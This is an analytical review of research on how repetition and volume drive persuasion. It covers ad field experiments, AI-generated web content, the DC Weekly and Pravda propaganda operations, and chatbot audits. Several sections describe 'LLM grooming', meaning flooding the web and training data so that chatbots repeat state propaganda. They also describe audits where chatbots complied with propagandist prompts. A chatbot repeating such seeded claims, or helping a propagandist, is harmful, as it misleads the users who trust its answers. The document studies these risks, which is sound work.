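*How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues, 2011) reports a field experiment in Texas governor Rick Perry's 2006 re-election campaign. The campaign let the researchers randomise when its television advertising began in 18 media markets and how much each market received. The main advertisement showed sweeping landscapes and everyday Texans while Perry spoke of his pride in the state. On the heaviest schedule, an average viewer would have seen about ten showings a week. The researchers surveyed voters by phone every day.

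*The Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads*, a summary by J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in randomised trials, reports that Perry's standing rose by 4.73 percentage points in weeks when the advertisements aired. The heaviest schedule produced a gain of about 6 points. A week after the advertising, the effect was −0.17 points, which is practically zero. Radio advertisements had no significant effect.

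How fast an effect fades determines whether repeated exposure can build on itself. Suppose each week of advertising moves opinion by e points, and a share r of any effect survives to the following week. After many weeks of steady advertising, the total effect approaches:

e + re + r²e + … = e / (1 − r)

If half of the effect survives each week (r = 0.5), the total approaches 2e. In Texas r was close to zero, so a longer campaign would have maintained the first-week effect without increasing it. The estimate of r is imprecise because there were only 18 markets, and a modest part of the effect may have lasted from week to week. The formula also assumes that every week's advertising works as well as the first, which is optimistic because belief levels off with repetition.

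The effects of written arguments can last longer than those of Perry's television advertisement. In *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018) found that reading one opinion piece moved people's views by about half a point on a seven-point scale, and that the change lasted at least a month. Content could explain the difference, since an op-ed gives reasons that a reader can remember, while Perry's advertisement mostly offered images and appeals to pride. Attention could also explain it, because the op-ed readers were taking part in a survey, while a television audience may be talking or out of the room.

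### Hundreds of online advertisements

*A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* (Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues, 2023) tested a much larger dose than usual, which addresses the common objection that field experiments use doses too small to matter. One American pollster compared field experiments to giving people a single potato chip and then checking their health.

Acronym, a left-leaning non-profit, spent $8.9 million in the eight months before the 2020 presidential election on advertising against Donald Trump and for Joe Biden. It targeted voters in five closely fought states who seemed persuadable and knew relatively little about politics, and it withheld the ads from a random control group. The analysis covers 1,999,282 people. Those whom Facebook could match to an account received an average of 754 ad impressions, or about three a day.

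| Group | Change in turnout (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Everyone | −0.06 (95 per cent confidence interval −0.30 to 0.17) |
| People leaning towards Biden | 0.4 (standard error 0.2) |
| People leaning towards Trump | −0.3 (standard error 0.3) |

The 0.7-point gap between the two groups of leaners was statistically significant (p = 0.036). Facebook matched only about 60 per cent of the people assigned to the advertising, so many never saw it. Dividing by 0.6 gives a rough gap of 1.2 points among the people the ads reached, which is still small for 754 impressions.

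Even that gap is less certain than it looks from its p-value. The team originally planned to compare people by party registration, but this was missing for 72 per cent of the sample. They switched to a statistical prediction of each person's support for Trump, and registered the change before seeing final turnout but after seeing data on early voting, where the gap turned out to be largest, at 1.0 point.

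Acronym wanted to change which candidate people supported, but the researchers could see only whether they voted. Someone who switched from Trump to Biden would have counted as no change, so the small effect on turnout doesn't show that the advertising failed to persuade anyone.

An impression is also a weak kind of exposure. Only 53 per cent of the videos played for at least two seconds while half visible, and people clicked on 1 per cent of the promoted news stories. The campaign used 536 advertisements, so a person who received an even mix would have been shown each one about 1.4 times. Particular claims may therefore have recurred rarely, even though the overall message recurred hundreds of times.

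The control group also saw plenty of political material from other sources. *Errata for A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* reports that Acronym accounted for 0.68 per cent of the roughly $978 million spent on Facebook advertising for federal races. The experiment therefore measures the effect of adding one more campaign to an election that already has many. An AI operator trying to influence a presidential vote would face similar competition, but one spreading a claim about an obscure local issue might not.

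*Null Effects of Social Media Ads on Voter Registration* (2023) reports three randomised trials in which digital ad campaigns reached many people and drew relatively high engagement but had no effect on registration among under-registered groups.

### How much advertisements differ

If some advertisements persuade far better than others, choosing the right message could matter more than showing it often. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small*, tested whether advertisements differ this much in 59 survey experiments with 49 advertisements and 34,000 people during the 2016 US presidential campaign. Participants watched one or two campaign advertisements, or one for car insurance, and answered questions straight afterwards.

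On average, an advertisement moved ratings of a candidate by 0.049 points on a five-point scale. It moved voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Attack advertisements did about as well as positive ones, and the same advertisement worked about equally well early and late in the campaign. Coppock and colleagues conclude that the effects are small whatever the message, sender, audience or setting.

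The differences between advertisements are small in absolute terms, but the estimated standard deviation of the true effects, 0.07 points, is larger than the average effect. If effects followed a bell curve, about one advertisement in four would be more than twice as effective as the average one. The tests could not rule out that all the advertisements were equally effective, so it is unclear how much a campaign could gain by picking the best. Professionals made all 49 advertisements, and including weaker messages might have widened the range of effects.

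The study tested the effect of one extra advertisement, not a whole campaign. The extra advertisement changed people's ratings of candidates by about the same amount in battleground states as elsewhere, even though people in battleground states see far more political advertising. Coppock and colleagues suggest that an advertisement may therefore work equally well however many others people have seen.

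The data barely support this. The margin of error on the difference in ratings was about 0.065 points, larger than the average effect itself. The effect on voting intentions was 1.7 percentage points lower in battleground states, with a standard error of 1.0, which tentatively suggests diminishing returns. People in battleground states also differ from other voters in ways other than the advertising they see.

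### Following creators for months

Sustained exposure changed political views in an experiment during the 2024 US election campaign. For *How social media creators shape mass politics*, Chmel, Kim and colleagues (2025) recruited 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 who regularly used Instagram, TikTok or YouTube. From August to December, the researchers encouraged some participants to follow five creators who had built large audiences by posting their own videos.

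Three groups of participants were encouraged to watch different types of creators. The first group's creators were progressives who posted mainly about politics. The second group's creators posted about subjects such as food, fashion or humour and occasionally made a video with a progressive message on health, the economy, democracy or climate change. The third group, a placebo, was given creators with almost no political content. A fourth group received no encouragement, and a fifth received a short email and text message every two weeks on the same issues that the second group's creators covered.

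Recommendations alone increased viewing only modestly. The main results come from participants who could also earn $20 on each of nine quizzes about the creators' non-political content. They reported watching 11 to 15 videos per creator, or 55 to 75 in total. At typical video lengths, that is about one to two hours over four months.

Shortly before the election, participants following either type of progressive creator held policy views about 0.1 standard deviations more liberal than those of the placebo group. That is just under 3 points out of 100 if the standard deviation is 27 points, as it was for the voting preferences that Epstein and colleagues measured. In January, when participants chose which causes should receive donations, following progressive creators raised giving to liberal over conservative causes by about 10 percentage points. Participants assigned to follow the mainly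 political creators were several percentage points more likely to report voting for Kamala Harris.

Part of the gap in policy views arose because the placebo group moved to the right. Chmel and colleagues think this happened because the quizzes made people spend more time on social media when conservative content was doing well. The donation choices are firmer evidence, because they differed from those of both the placebo group and the group that received no encouragement.

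Two of the researchers worked with the organisation that paid the mostly apolitical creators to make their policy videos. They helped with the design and interpretation but had no access to the data.

### Trust, choice, content and attention

The creator experiment and the study of Acronym's advertising found similar results for turnout, the outcome they share. Following creators had no detectable effect on turnout, registration or protest, and Acronym's advertising had no average effect on turnout. Following creators did change policy views and reported votes, but nobody measured how the advertising affected people's views. Much of the apparent contrast between the effects of a few dozen videos and 754 advertisements therefore comes from differences in the outcomes measured.

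The conditions also differed in several ways at once.

| | Trivia texts | Texas television | Acronym's advertising | Creators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Researchers with nothing to gain | A sitting governor | A political group, often promoting news articles | People whom participants came to know |
| Choice | People signed up for the texts | None | None | An algorithm matched creators to people's tastes |
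| Content | The same statement | Mainly one advertisement | 536 advertisements | New videos from the same people |
| Attention | A paid reply to each text | Unknown | Often under two seconds | Paid quizzes |
| Rival messages | None | Few, early in the campaign | Many | Many |

Chmel and colleagues emphasise trust. Participants rated the mostly apolitical creators as more informative and trustworthy than the others, and persuasion was greatest among people who felt connected to their creators. But the researchers didn't assign trust at random, and people may come to trust a creator because they find the arguments convincing.

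The emails and text messages raised the same issues without a familiar person delivering them, so comparing them with the creators partly tests whether trust mattered. The messages generally had smaller effects, but they also took less time to read and came with no quizzes. The difference could therefore be due to trust, attention or both.

Paying for attention was expensive. Participants in the quiz groups won the $20 about 63 per cent of the time, or roughly $113 each over nine quizzes. Acronym spent $4.46 per voter. Popular creators get this attention without paying for it because people enjoy their videos, and regular followers probably trust them more than paid participants do. Generative AI could produce another 536 advertisements at almost no cost, but it would be harder to create a persona that people want to watch for four months. The experiment tested only human creators, so it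 did not show whether an AI-generated persona could earn the same loyalty.

### Comparisons of volume

Field experiments can show whether repeated exposure still matters after weeks of competing messages, which a single laboratory session cannot. They provide much less evidence about how many exposures are needed for an effect. Fazio and colleagues varied the number of repetitions precisely, but only for trivia. The Texas researchers, who randomised the volume of advertising across markets, could not control how many times each voter saw the ads.

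The creator experiment allows a rough comparison between different amounts of political content. About 20 per cent of the mostly apolitical creators' videos touched on politics, compared with 77 per cent for the mainly political creators. If participants watched a typical mix, viewers of the mostly apolitical creators saw around 13 political videos and viewers of the mainly political creators saw around 50. The first group's policy views moved slightly more, and the second group's views of parties and candidates moved slightly more, with little reliable difference between the groups. Seeing nearly four times as much political content therefore did not clearly increase the overall effect, although the creators also differed in style, partisanship and how much viewers trusted them.

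## Observations of AI content and influence campaigns in use

Outside field experiments, where researchers decide who receives a message, most messages reach few people. Observations of real content and campaigns can show how much of a larger output people see, though they rarely show how seeing it affects their beliefs. Volume here means both the amount of content produced and the number of people who come across it.

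### Output and audience

About one in four web pages that an automated program could collect in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited (95 per cent credible interval 22.9 to 24.4 per cent), according to *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026). The share is growing faster each year.

Software that detects AI text misses some of it and wrongly flags some human writing, so the raw count needs correcting. If a detector catches a share s of AI pages and wrongly flags a share f of human pages, then:

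true share = (share flagged − f) / (s − f)

Suppose a detector flags 95 per cent of AI-written pages and 5 per cent of human-written ones. If it flags 27 per cent of all pages, the true AI share is about 24 per cent. The same detector would flag 5 per cent of pages from before language models existed, which is why uncorrected figures show AI text in years when there was almost none. The study's model is more elaborate but makes the same kind of correction.

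The study suggests that AI text plays a growing role in what people see, but it counted crawled pages rather than visits, so a page with no visitors had the same weight as a newspaper's front page. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) has a similar limit. It scores each candidate from 0 to 1 by how much of the campaign's text and images detectors attribute to AI, across websites, X and email. The score doesn't account for audience size, so a candidate with no followers could score 1.

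The supply of AI content is easier to compare with its audience in music, because a streaming service can count both uploads and plays. Deezer reported in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (October 2026) that it received nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. Those tracks made up only 1 to 3 per cent of streams. In 2025, up to 85 per cent of the streams of AI tracks were fraudulent. If that still holds, genuine plays of AI music could be as little as 0.15 to 0.45 per cent of all streams.

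Deezer keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations, and every new upload competes with decades of existing songs, so these figures don't prove that listeners dislike AI music. Most new music by humans probably gets few plays too. Similarly, a platform can shrink the audience for AI political posts without deleting them, and new posts compete with everything already online. The fraudulent streams are also a reason to distrust view counts, which may include views by software.

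Some AI content reaches a large audience. Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK*, studied 112 items that the fact-checking charity Full Fact had investigated over fifteen months. People in the UK saw these items tens of millions of times, an average of a few hundred thousand views each. Fact-checkers tend to pick items that have already spread, so the typical fake gets far fewer views. AI's role was certain in only 33 of the 112 cases.

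Even in this sample, the researchers judged that 66 items had little or no potential to cause specific harm, in 24 cases because too few people believed them. They judged that the other 46 items could do harm, either directly or by adding to the effect of repeated exposure to similar claims. Nobody measured whether the items changed anyone's beliefs.

### A propaganda site before and after AI

The best before-and-after evidence comes from DC Weekly, a site that posed as an American news outlet. The BBC and researchers at Clemson University revealed in December 2023 that it belonged to a Russian influence operation. Until 20 September 2023, the site copied articles from other sites almost word for word. It then began using an OpenAI language model to rewrite them, which was evident because some articles still contained the model's notes.

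Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, collected 22,889 of the site's articles from April to November 2023. After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in the busier part of the earlier period. It had slowed down in the two months before the switch, so comparing against those months would have exaggerated the increase. Another change inside the operation at the same time could also have contributed to the increase.

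They also report that the site's topics became more diverse. A statistical model divided each article among 28 topics, and they calculated the entropy of the result:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the article that belongs to topic i. An article entirely about one topic scores zero, and the score rises as topics mix. The average score rose from 0.29 to 0.45, but it measures how mixed each article is, not how many topics the site covers. A site with 28 articles, each entirely about a different topic, would score zero. The site's change in sources is better evidence of breadth. It had relied on a few highly partisan outlets, then began drawing on Fox News and translated Russian state media.

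Wack and colleagues showed 880 Americans articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn at random from ten published before the site's switch to AI and ten published after it. Articles from both periods raised agreement with their main point. The older articles did so slightly more, but the difference could be due to chance, and people found the site equally credible in both periods. AI therefore seems to have let the site publish more without making each article much less persuasive. However, these people read the articles in a survey, and the study did not measure how many people read them on the site itself.

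The stories that spread were a small part of the output. DC Weekly helped launder more than a dozen invented stories, mostly about Ukrainian corruption. Tens of thousands of social media users, including members of Congress, repeated one claiming that President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts. Wack and colleagues think the thousands of rewritten articles served mainly to make the site look like a real newspaper. If so, the volume helped disguise a few carefully made fabrications. The survey can't confirm this, because it tested articles and not the effect of seeing a whole site of them.

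### The operations OpenAI reported in October 2026

More recent operations show a similar contrast between what is easy to produce and what spreads. On 8 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had banned accounts behind Russian and Iranian campaigns that combined ChatGPT with older methods, The Record reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*.

The Russian operators ran a research centre in Latin America as a front, and its local staff apparently didn't know whom they were working for. The operators used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents, and some of their claims spread far enough to draw official denials. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists, and about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 articles under those names. The same operators also posted AI-written comments on social media, which appeared to draw little attention.

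Comments are the easiest of these formats to produce in bulk, but they were the least successful. The fake documents and articles drew credibility from a supposed leak, a research centre or an established outlet, which took human work to arrange. An official denial shows that someone thought a claim worth answering, but it does not show that the public believed it. The denial also exposes new people to the claim, although laboratory experiments suggest that people who first see a claim marked as false usually end up believing it less.

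OpenAI could describe only the operations it caught using its products, so an operation that ran an open model on its own computers would not appear in OpenAI's records. The company also has an interest in showing that it finds these campaigns early. Its account is good evidence of how operators use AI but weak evidence of how much influence they have.

### Russian posts on Twitter in 2016

Measuring influence requires data on what people were exposed to and on the same people's opinions. Eady and colleagues had both for the 2016 Russian campaign, which predates generative AI. They collected people's Twitter feeds and surveyed the same people before and during the election campaign.

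Respondents' feeds contained 786,634 posts from foreign influence campaigns over eight months, and 86 per cent of them were Russian. One per cent of respondents accounted for 70 per cent of the exposures to Russian posts, an average of about 30,000 each, or more than 100 a day. The most exposed 10 per cent accounted for 98 per cent of these exposures, so everyone else averaged about ten Russian posts over the eight months, too few for much repetition of any one claim.

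Having many accounts did little to spread the campaign, since 1 per cent of the Russian accounts produced 89 per cent of the content in people's feeds. Most of it arrived through retweets by ordinary users. In the last month, the average respondent's feed had about 4 Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians.

Eady and colleagues found no meaningful link between exposure and changes in people's positions on eight policy issues, their view of how far apart the candidates were, or their vote. Because a study can also miss an effect by being too small, they used equivalence testing to determine how large a link the data could exclude. For 17 of 18 outcomes, they could exclude a link larger than 0.2 standard deviations.

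On a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 27 points, 0.2 standard deviations is about 5 points, so this test rules out a dramatic shift but not a modest one. The creators in the experiment by Chmel and colleagues moved policy views by about half as much, and this test could have missed a link of that size. The test's estimates were smaller still, at around 0.05 standard deviations.

The estimated change in votes was 0.18 percentage points away from Trump, with a 90 per cent interval from 1.15 points away from him to 0.78 points towards him. Only about a fifth of American adults used Twitter, so if they voted at the same rate as everyone else, the upper end of that interval amounts to about 0.16 points across the whole electorate. Each vote that moves from Clinton to Trump changes the margin by two votes, so a shift of that size could have decided Michigan, which Trump won by about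 0.23 points. It could not have decided Pennsylvania or Wisconsin, which he won by more than 0.7 points each, and Clinton would have needed all three states to win.

These intervals account only for chance error. Exposure was not random, so people who saw more Russian posts may have been changing their views for other reasons. Comparing each person's answers with their earlier ones removes the effect of stable differences such as age or party, but not of differences in how opinions were already changing. Strong Republicans saw about nine times as many Russian posts as Democrats or independents did. Most of them already supported Trump, so the study provides little evidence of how the same posts would have affected undecided voters.

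The surveys didn't measure whether people believed particular false claims, so the campaign could have produced an illusory truth effect without changing policy views or votes. The result also doesn't cover other platforms or the emails that Russian hackers stole and leaked. Eady and colleagues suggest that the campaign may have done the most harm by convincing Americans that it had worked, which damaged trust in elections.

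The study is evidence against the common inference that Russian posts had a large effect on the election because 32 million people could have seen one. A swarm of AI accounts would still have to reach people outside a small group that is already sympathetic.

### Repetition aimed at chatbots

A campaign with few human readers may still reach people if chatbots and search engines repeat its claims. The Pravda network is the main example. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) describes the network as about 150 sites that only republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. It published 3.6 million articles in 2024, or about 65 a day per site. The Decoder reports that one of the sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day, so it had at most about 15 visitors per new article.

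By 2026 the network had nearly 300 active sites. It published 6.3 million articles in 2025, according to an audit by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites (Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez, 2026, *Claude's Foreign-Influence Problem*). In 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a non-profit, warned that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots, a tactic it called "LLM grooming" after the large language models that chatbots run on.

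The articles could reach a chatbot through its training data or through a web search it runs to answer a question. Developers can leave known sites out of the training data, as *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes for one model. Keeping the articles out of search-based answers is harder. The Decoder reports that after Microsoft's Copilot stopped quoting Pravda sites directly, it began citing the network's posts on the Russian platform VK.

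Either route changes the effect of publishing a claim many times. A million copies on websites nobody reads don't expose anyone to the claim repeatedly. If a chatbot then states the claim to someone who asks, that person sees it once, from a source they may trust more than the original. Because the chatbot has removed the distrusted source, the reader doesn't have to forget that source before the claim can persuade them.

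### Why the chatbot audits disagree

Estimates of how often chatbots repeat such claims range from one answer in twenty to one in three. In early 2025 NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the Pravda network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claim in 33.55 per cent of answers, debunked it in 48.22 per cent and gave no answer in 18.22 per cent, according to infoDOCKET (2025).

A few weeks later, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, put 13 questions to four chatbots, repeating each one from Britain and Switzerland to get 416 answers. Only 5 per cent of the answers supported a false claim. Eight per cent cited a Pravda site, and most of those that did warned that the claim was unverified or disputed.

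The choice of questions could explain much of the gap. NewsGuard asks about each claim as a neutral user, as someone who assumes that the claim is true, and as a propagandist who wants help spreading it. If chatbots complied with every propagandist prompt and never gave misleading answers to the other two kinds, the overall rate would be 33 per cent. That is an extreme case, but it shows that the headline figure doesn't measure the risk to an ordinary user. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), an audit for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, found Russian state-attributed sources in 11 per cent of answers to neutral questions and 24 per cent of answers to hostile ones.

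The choice of chatbots also matters. In a separate NewsGuard audit in May 2025, Anthropic's Claude gave false information in 3 of 45 answers, close to the rate that Alyukov and colleagues found across the four chatbots they tested. Alyukov and colleagues also object that NewsGuard didn't publish all its questions or its scoring rules, and that it mixed up answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation. Their own 416 answers come from only 13 questions, so different questions could have produced a quite different rate.

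The more important disagreement is over why chatbots repeat the claims. Alyukov and colleagues blame data voids, subjects on which reliable information is scarce. Of the 34 answers that cited Pravda sites, 14 came from questions that NewsGuard had used, 20 from questions about very specific claims in Pravda stories, and none from questions about widely debunked claims. If the volume of Pravda stories had shaped the chatbots' answers, the citations should have appeared across all kinds of question.

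In an experiment by Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), reported in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, a single page on a poorly covered subject appeared in 31 per cent of answers, which suggests that gaps in coverage matter. Alyukov and colleagues argue that a network trying to exploit gaps would concentrate on obscure topics, whereas Pravda copies everything. But copying everything will still fill many gaps by accident. Riddle, a site that covers Russian politics, sees no contradiction between Alyukov and colleagues' findings and NewsGuard's. On this reading, publishing millions of articles helps because they cover many subjects, and repeating the same claim adds little.

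Later audits report different failure rates, partly because they define failure differently. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) covers false claims in the news generally. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) counts muddled answers as failures. Lin and Blachez (2026), in *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West, Their Chatbots Fail*, also count refusals, which are the main reason Chinese chatbots failed more often (53 per cent) than Western ones (24 per cent).

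| Date of test or report | Source | Claims and chatbots | What counted | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | infoDOCKET | Pravda network claims, ten chatbots | Repeated the claim | 34% |
| April 2025 | Alyukov and colleagues | Pravda network claims, four chatbots | Supported the claim | 5% |
| October 2025 | Maristany de las Casas | Questions on the war in Ukraine, four chatbots | Cited a Russian state-attributed source | 18% |
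| January 2026 | NewsGuard | Claims in the news, 11 chatbots | Repeated the claim | More than 28% |
| April 2026 | Marchl and colleagues | Pro-Kremlin claims, Claude only, ordinary users' questions | Repeated the claim | 15% |
| July 2026 | NPR | Russian, Chinese and Iranian claims, six chatbots | Failed to debunk the claim | About 25% |
| August 2026 | Lin and Blachez | Pro-China claims, ten Western chatbots | Failed to debunk the claim | 24% |

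The table can't show a trend, because the claims and chatbots change from row to row. Even the audits of a single chatbot are too small to show one. Marchl and colleagues describe Claude's 15 per cent as a sharp increase from seven earlier audits, in which it cited Russian state-affiliated sources 4 per cent of the time. But the 15 per cent is 3 answers out of 20, with a confidence interval of about 3 to 38 per cent.

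NPR's test is the most useful for judging what chatbots add, because it compared them with ordinary search. Chatbots left a falsehood completely unchallenged, the worst kind of failure, less often than the first page of search results did, while the AI summaries that appear above those results did so more often. Google objected that the questions were rare and not typical of how people search. None of these audits measured how many people ask such questions, so the failure rates alone can't give the number of exposures.

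Exposing the Pravda network may also help it. Marc Faddoul of AI Forensics, a non-profit that audits algorithms, told NewsGuard that news coverage linking to the network's sites could raise their position in search results.

### State media in training data

The stronger evidence that a large volume of text can change a chatbot's answers concerns state-controlled media. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched a public collection of Chinese-language training text for long passages that also appeared in articles the Chinese state had scripted or curated. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 per cent of the collection, about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. For some keywords naming political leaders or institutions, the share reached 24 per cent. Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came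 from known government or news sites, so most of the text had spread to other sites.

To test whether such text affects a model, the team trained Llama 2, an older open model, further on different kinds of Chinese text. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave answers in Chinese that were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80 per cent of the time. Ordinary Chinese web text and unscripted state news also made its answers more favourable, but less so. The model was small and had seen little Chinese before, so the same number of articles would probably change a large commercial model much less.

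Commercial models show a matching pattern. In a blind comparison described on the project's website, Waight and colleagues had nine people rate answers to the same political questions in two languages. They rated the Chinese answer more favourable to China's institutions and leaders in 75.3 per cent of cases. Across 37 countries, models answering in the local language were also more favourable to the government where the press was less free. Other cultural differences between languages could explain some of this, and the researchers base their argument on all six of their studies together.

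Language could matter for particular false claims too. NewsGuard tested 11 chatbots in Mandarin and English on ten pro-China falsehoods and concluded that Mandarin speakers are far more likely to be exposed to such claims. State media can make up a much larger share of web data in languages with less text online, as much as 17.8 per cent in Uyghur according to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026).

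A government that controls its press can publish its own version of events many times and censor the alternatives, an advantage the Pravda network lacks in English. Waight and colleagues think such governments' influence on chatbots has so far been unintentional, but they warn that states now have a reason to seek it. The researchers measured the chatbots' answers, not the opinions of people who read them.

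## Estimates that combine reach with effect per person

Estimating a campaign's total influence requires audience counts, which show how many people it could have influenced, and experiments, which show how much a message changes the views of people who see it. In these estimates, volume mostly means reach, and repetition is a separate factor.

### The formula

In its simplest form, the calculation is one multiplication:

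total impact = people reached × average effect per person

If a post about vaccines moves 50,000 readers by 0.2 points each on a 100-point scale, its impact is 10,000 person-points, where one person-point is one person moving by one point. Some readers see the post again, and the effect fades, so a fuller version has two more terms:

total impact = N × e × g(k) × s(t)

N is the number of people reached, and e is the effect of one exposure. The term g(k) is the effect of k exposures as a multiple of the effect of one, and s(t) is the share of the effect that remains after time t. The value of g(10) would be 10 if all ten exposures worked equally well, and 1 if only the first had any effect. The multiple can also be negative, as with the hostile audience for climate messages that the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health describes.

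Using one average k can mislead when a few heavy users receive most of the exposures, as in the Russian Twitter campaign. If each exposure adds less than the one before, the average overstates the total effect, so the calculation has to treat heavy and light users separately.

### Why reach usually decides the ranking

In *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, Tappin argues that reach (N) varies more than effect per person (e). Popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, but the most persuasive messages are rarely that many times as persuasive as average ones. Suppose a typical post reaches 10,000 people and moves them by 0.1 points each, for an impact of 1,000 person-points. A post four times as persuasive would have an impact of 4,000 with the same audience, while a typical post with a hundred times the audience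 would have an impact of 100,000.

Messages of the same kind seem to differ little in persuasiveness. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) had four AI models argue that illegal immigrants should qualify for lower, in-state college fees. The most persuasive model raised support by 22 percentage points and the least persuasive by 19. A human campaign video raised it by 13.5 points, so even a chatbot and an advertisement differed only by a factor of about 1.5. On the minimum wage the factor was 2.3, though the figure for the advertisement came from an earlier study and was adjusted for differences between the participants.

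The gap can be much wider between formats. Schmid and Bauer (2025), in *Impact of Exposure to Health Misinformation on Belief in Health Misinformation*, combined 14 studies and found that longer texts raised belief by g = 0.41, about seven times the 0.06 for short statements. The true effect of short statements could be zero, in which case showing them to more people would not change beliefs. Tappin's argument is therefore safer for comparing posts with each other than for comparing posts with conversations.

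This kind of estimate is also more useful for explaining which content had the most impact than for deciding what an operator should do next. An operator can make a chatbot more persuasive with one extra instruction, but can't get an audience of millions that way. Even heavy sharing may reach few people. According to AAAS's *Studied on social media*, 2,107 people in a sample of 664,391 US voters on Twitter shared 80 per cent of the fake news during the 2020 election, mostly through persistent manual retweeting. They reached about 5 per cent of the registered voters on the platform.

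Tappin's argument is about reach, so it doesn't support the idea that showing a claim a hundred times to the same ten thousand people would be as effective as showing it once to a million.

### Vaccine headlines on Facebook

Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand combined reach with effect per person for vaccine links on Facebook in the first three months of 2021. According to MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024), they first showed thousands of people headlines from 130 vaccine stories and measured the change in their intention to get vaccinated. Other people rated the headlines for qualities such as plausibility and political leaning. The quality that reliably predicted a headline's effect was how strongly it suggested that the vaccine was harmful to health.

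The team then used crowd ratings and language-processing software to predict the effect of all 13,206 vaccine links widely viewed on Facebook, and combined each prediction with the number of users who had viewed the link. *Study*, a news report from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota, gives the main results.

| | Links that fact-checkers flagged as false | Unflagged links that cast doubt on the vaccine |
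|---|---|---|
| Views | 8.7 million | Hundreds of millions |
| Effect per view | Larger | Smaller |
| Change in vaccination intentions, averaged over 233 million US users | −0.05 points | −2.28 points |

The unflagged links had about 46 times the impact of the flagged links. The flagged links received one view for every 27 users, so a loss of 0.05 points per user implies a loss of roughly 1.3 points per view. If the unflagged links had the same effect per view, they would have needed 400 million views to have their estimated impact. Their effect per view was smaller, so they must have had more views than that, over 46 times as many as the flagged links. This difference in reach outweighed the flagged links' greater persuasiveness.

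Much of the impact came from respectable newspapers. One *Chicago Tribune* headline reported that a healthy doctor had died two weeks after receiving the vaccine and that authorities were investigating. Nearly 55 million people saw it, more than six times the views of all the flagged links combined. The article said the cause of death was uncertain, but most people who see a headline on social media probably never open the article.

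Flagging may have been one reason so few people saw the outright falsehoods, so the result doesn't show that they would spread poorly without moderation. An operator who used AI to write suggestive but accurate headlines might avoid being flagged, but would still lack a newspaper's audience.

The absolute figures are less certain than the ranking because they come from a survey, where people pay more attention to headlines than they would in a feed. If that inflates the effect of both kinds of link by the same proportion, the ratio is still 46, but the actual loss is smaller than 2.28 points. The team's exploratory estimate that up to 3 million more Americans might have been vaccinated without this content is uncertain for the same reason.

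Adding the effects together also assumes that the third sceptical headline a person sees has as much effect as the first. Many people must have seen several, because more than 400 million views among 233 million users is an average of nearly two each. Few people saw even one flagged link, so diminishing returns would reduce the total for unflagged links more, but the diminishing returns would have to be extreme to close a 46-fold gap.

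### The price of a persuaded voter

Facebook's data recorded who had already seen each link, but a campaign that wants people to talk to a chatbot has to find them first. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) estimated the cost of finding them. They use the political scientist John Zaller's idea that persuasion has two steps, receiving a message and accepting it. Most experiments on AI persuasion measure only acceptance.

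In their first experiment, a chatbot and a three-minute video of a teacher were about equally good at winning support for in-state college fees for illegal immigrants. Each raised support by about 13 percentage points at once and 5 points about a month later. The cost calculation uses the later figure:

cost per persuaded person = cost per exposure ÷ lasting effect per exposure

To find the cost of an exposure, the team bought advertisements on Meta's platforms that invited people to chat, then tried offering a dollar for taking part. They also priced conversations on Prolific, a website where people take surveys for money.

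| Method | Cost per exposure | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per persuaded person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, through a Meta advertisement | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 |
| Chatbot, through a Meta advertisement offering $1 | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 |
| Chatbot, through Prolific | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 |
| YouTube advertisement that viewers can't skip | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 |

A "persuaded person" here is one more supporter of a policy, which is not the same as one more vote for a candidate.

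The chatbots' apparent cost advantage in the table depends on an assumption about how much of each effect would survive in the real world. Chen and colleagues assumed that all of the chatbot's effect would survive, but only 1 per cent of the video's survey effect. They had asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners to estimate the figure for video, and the median answer was 14 per cent. They used the lowest answer because real campaigns often have minimal effects and experts tend to be overconfident.

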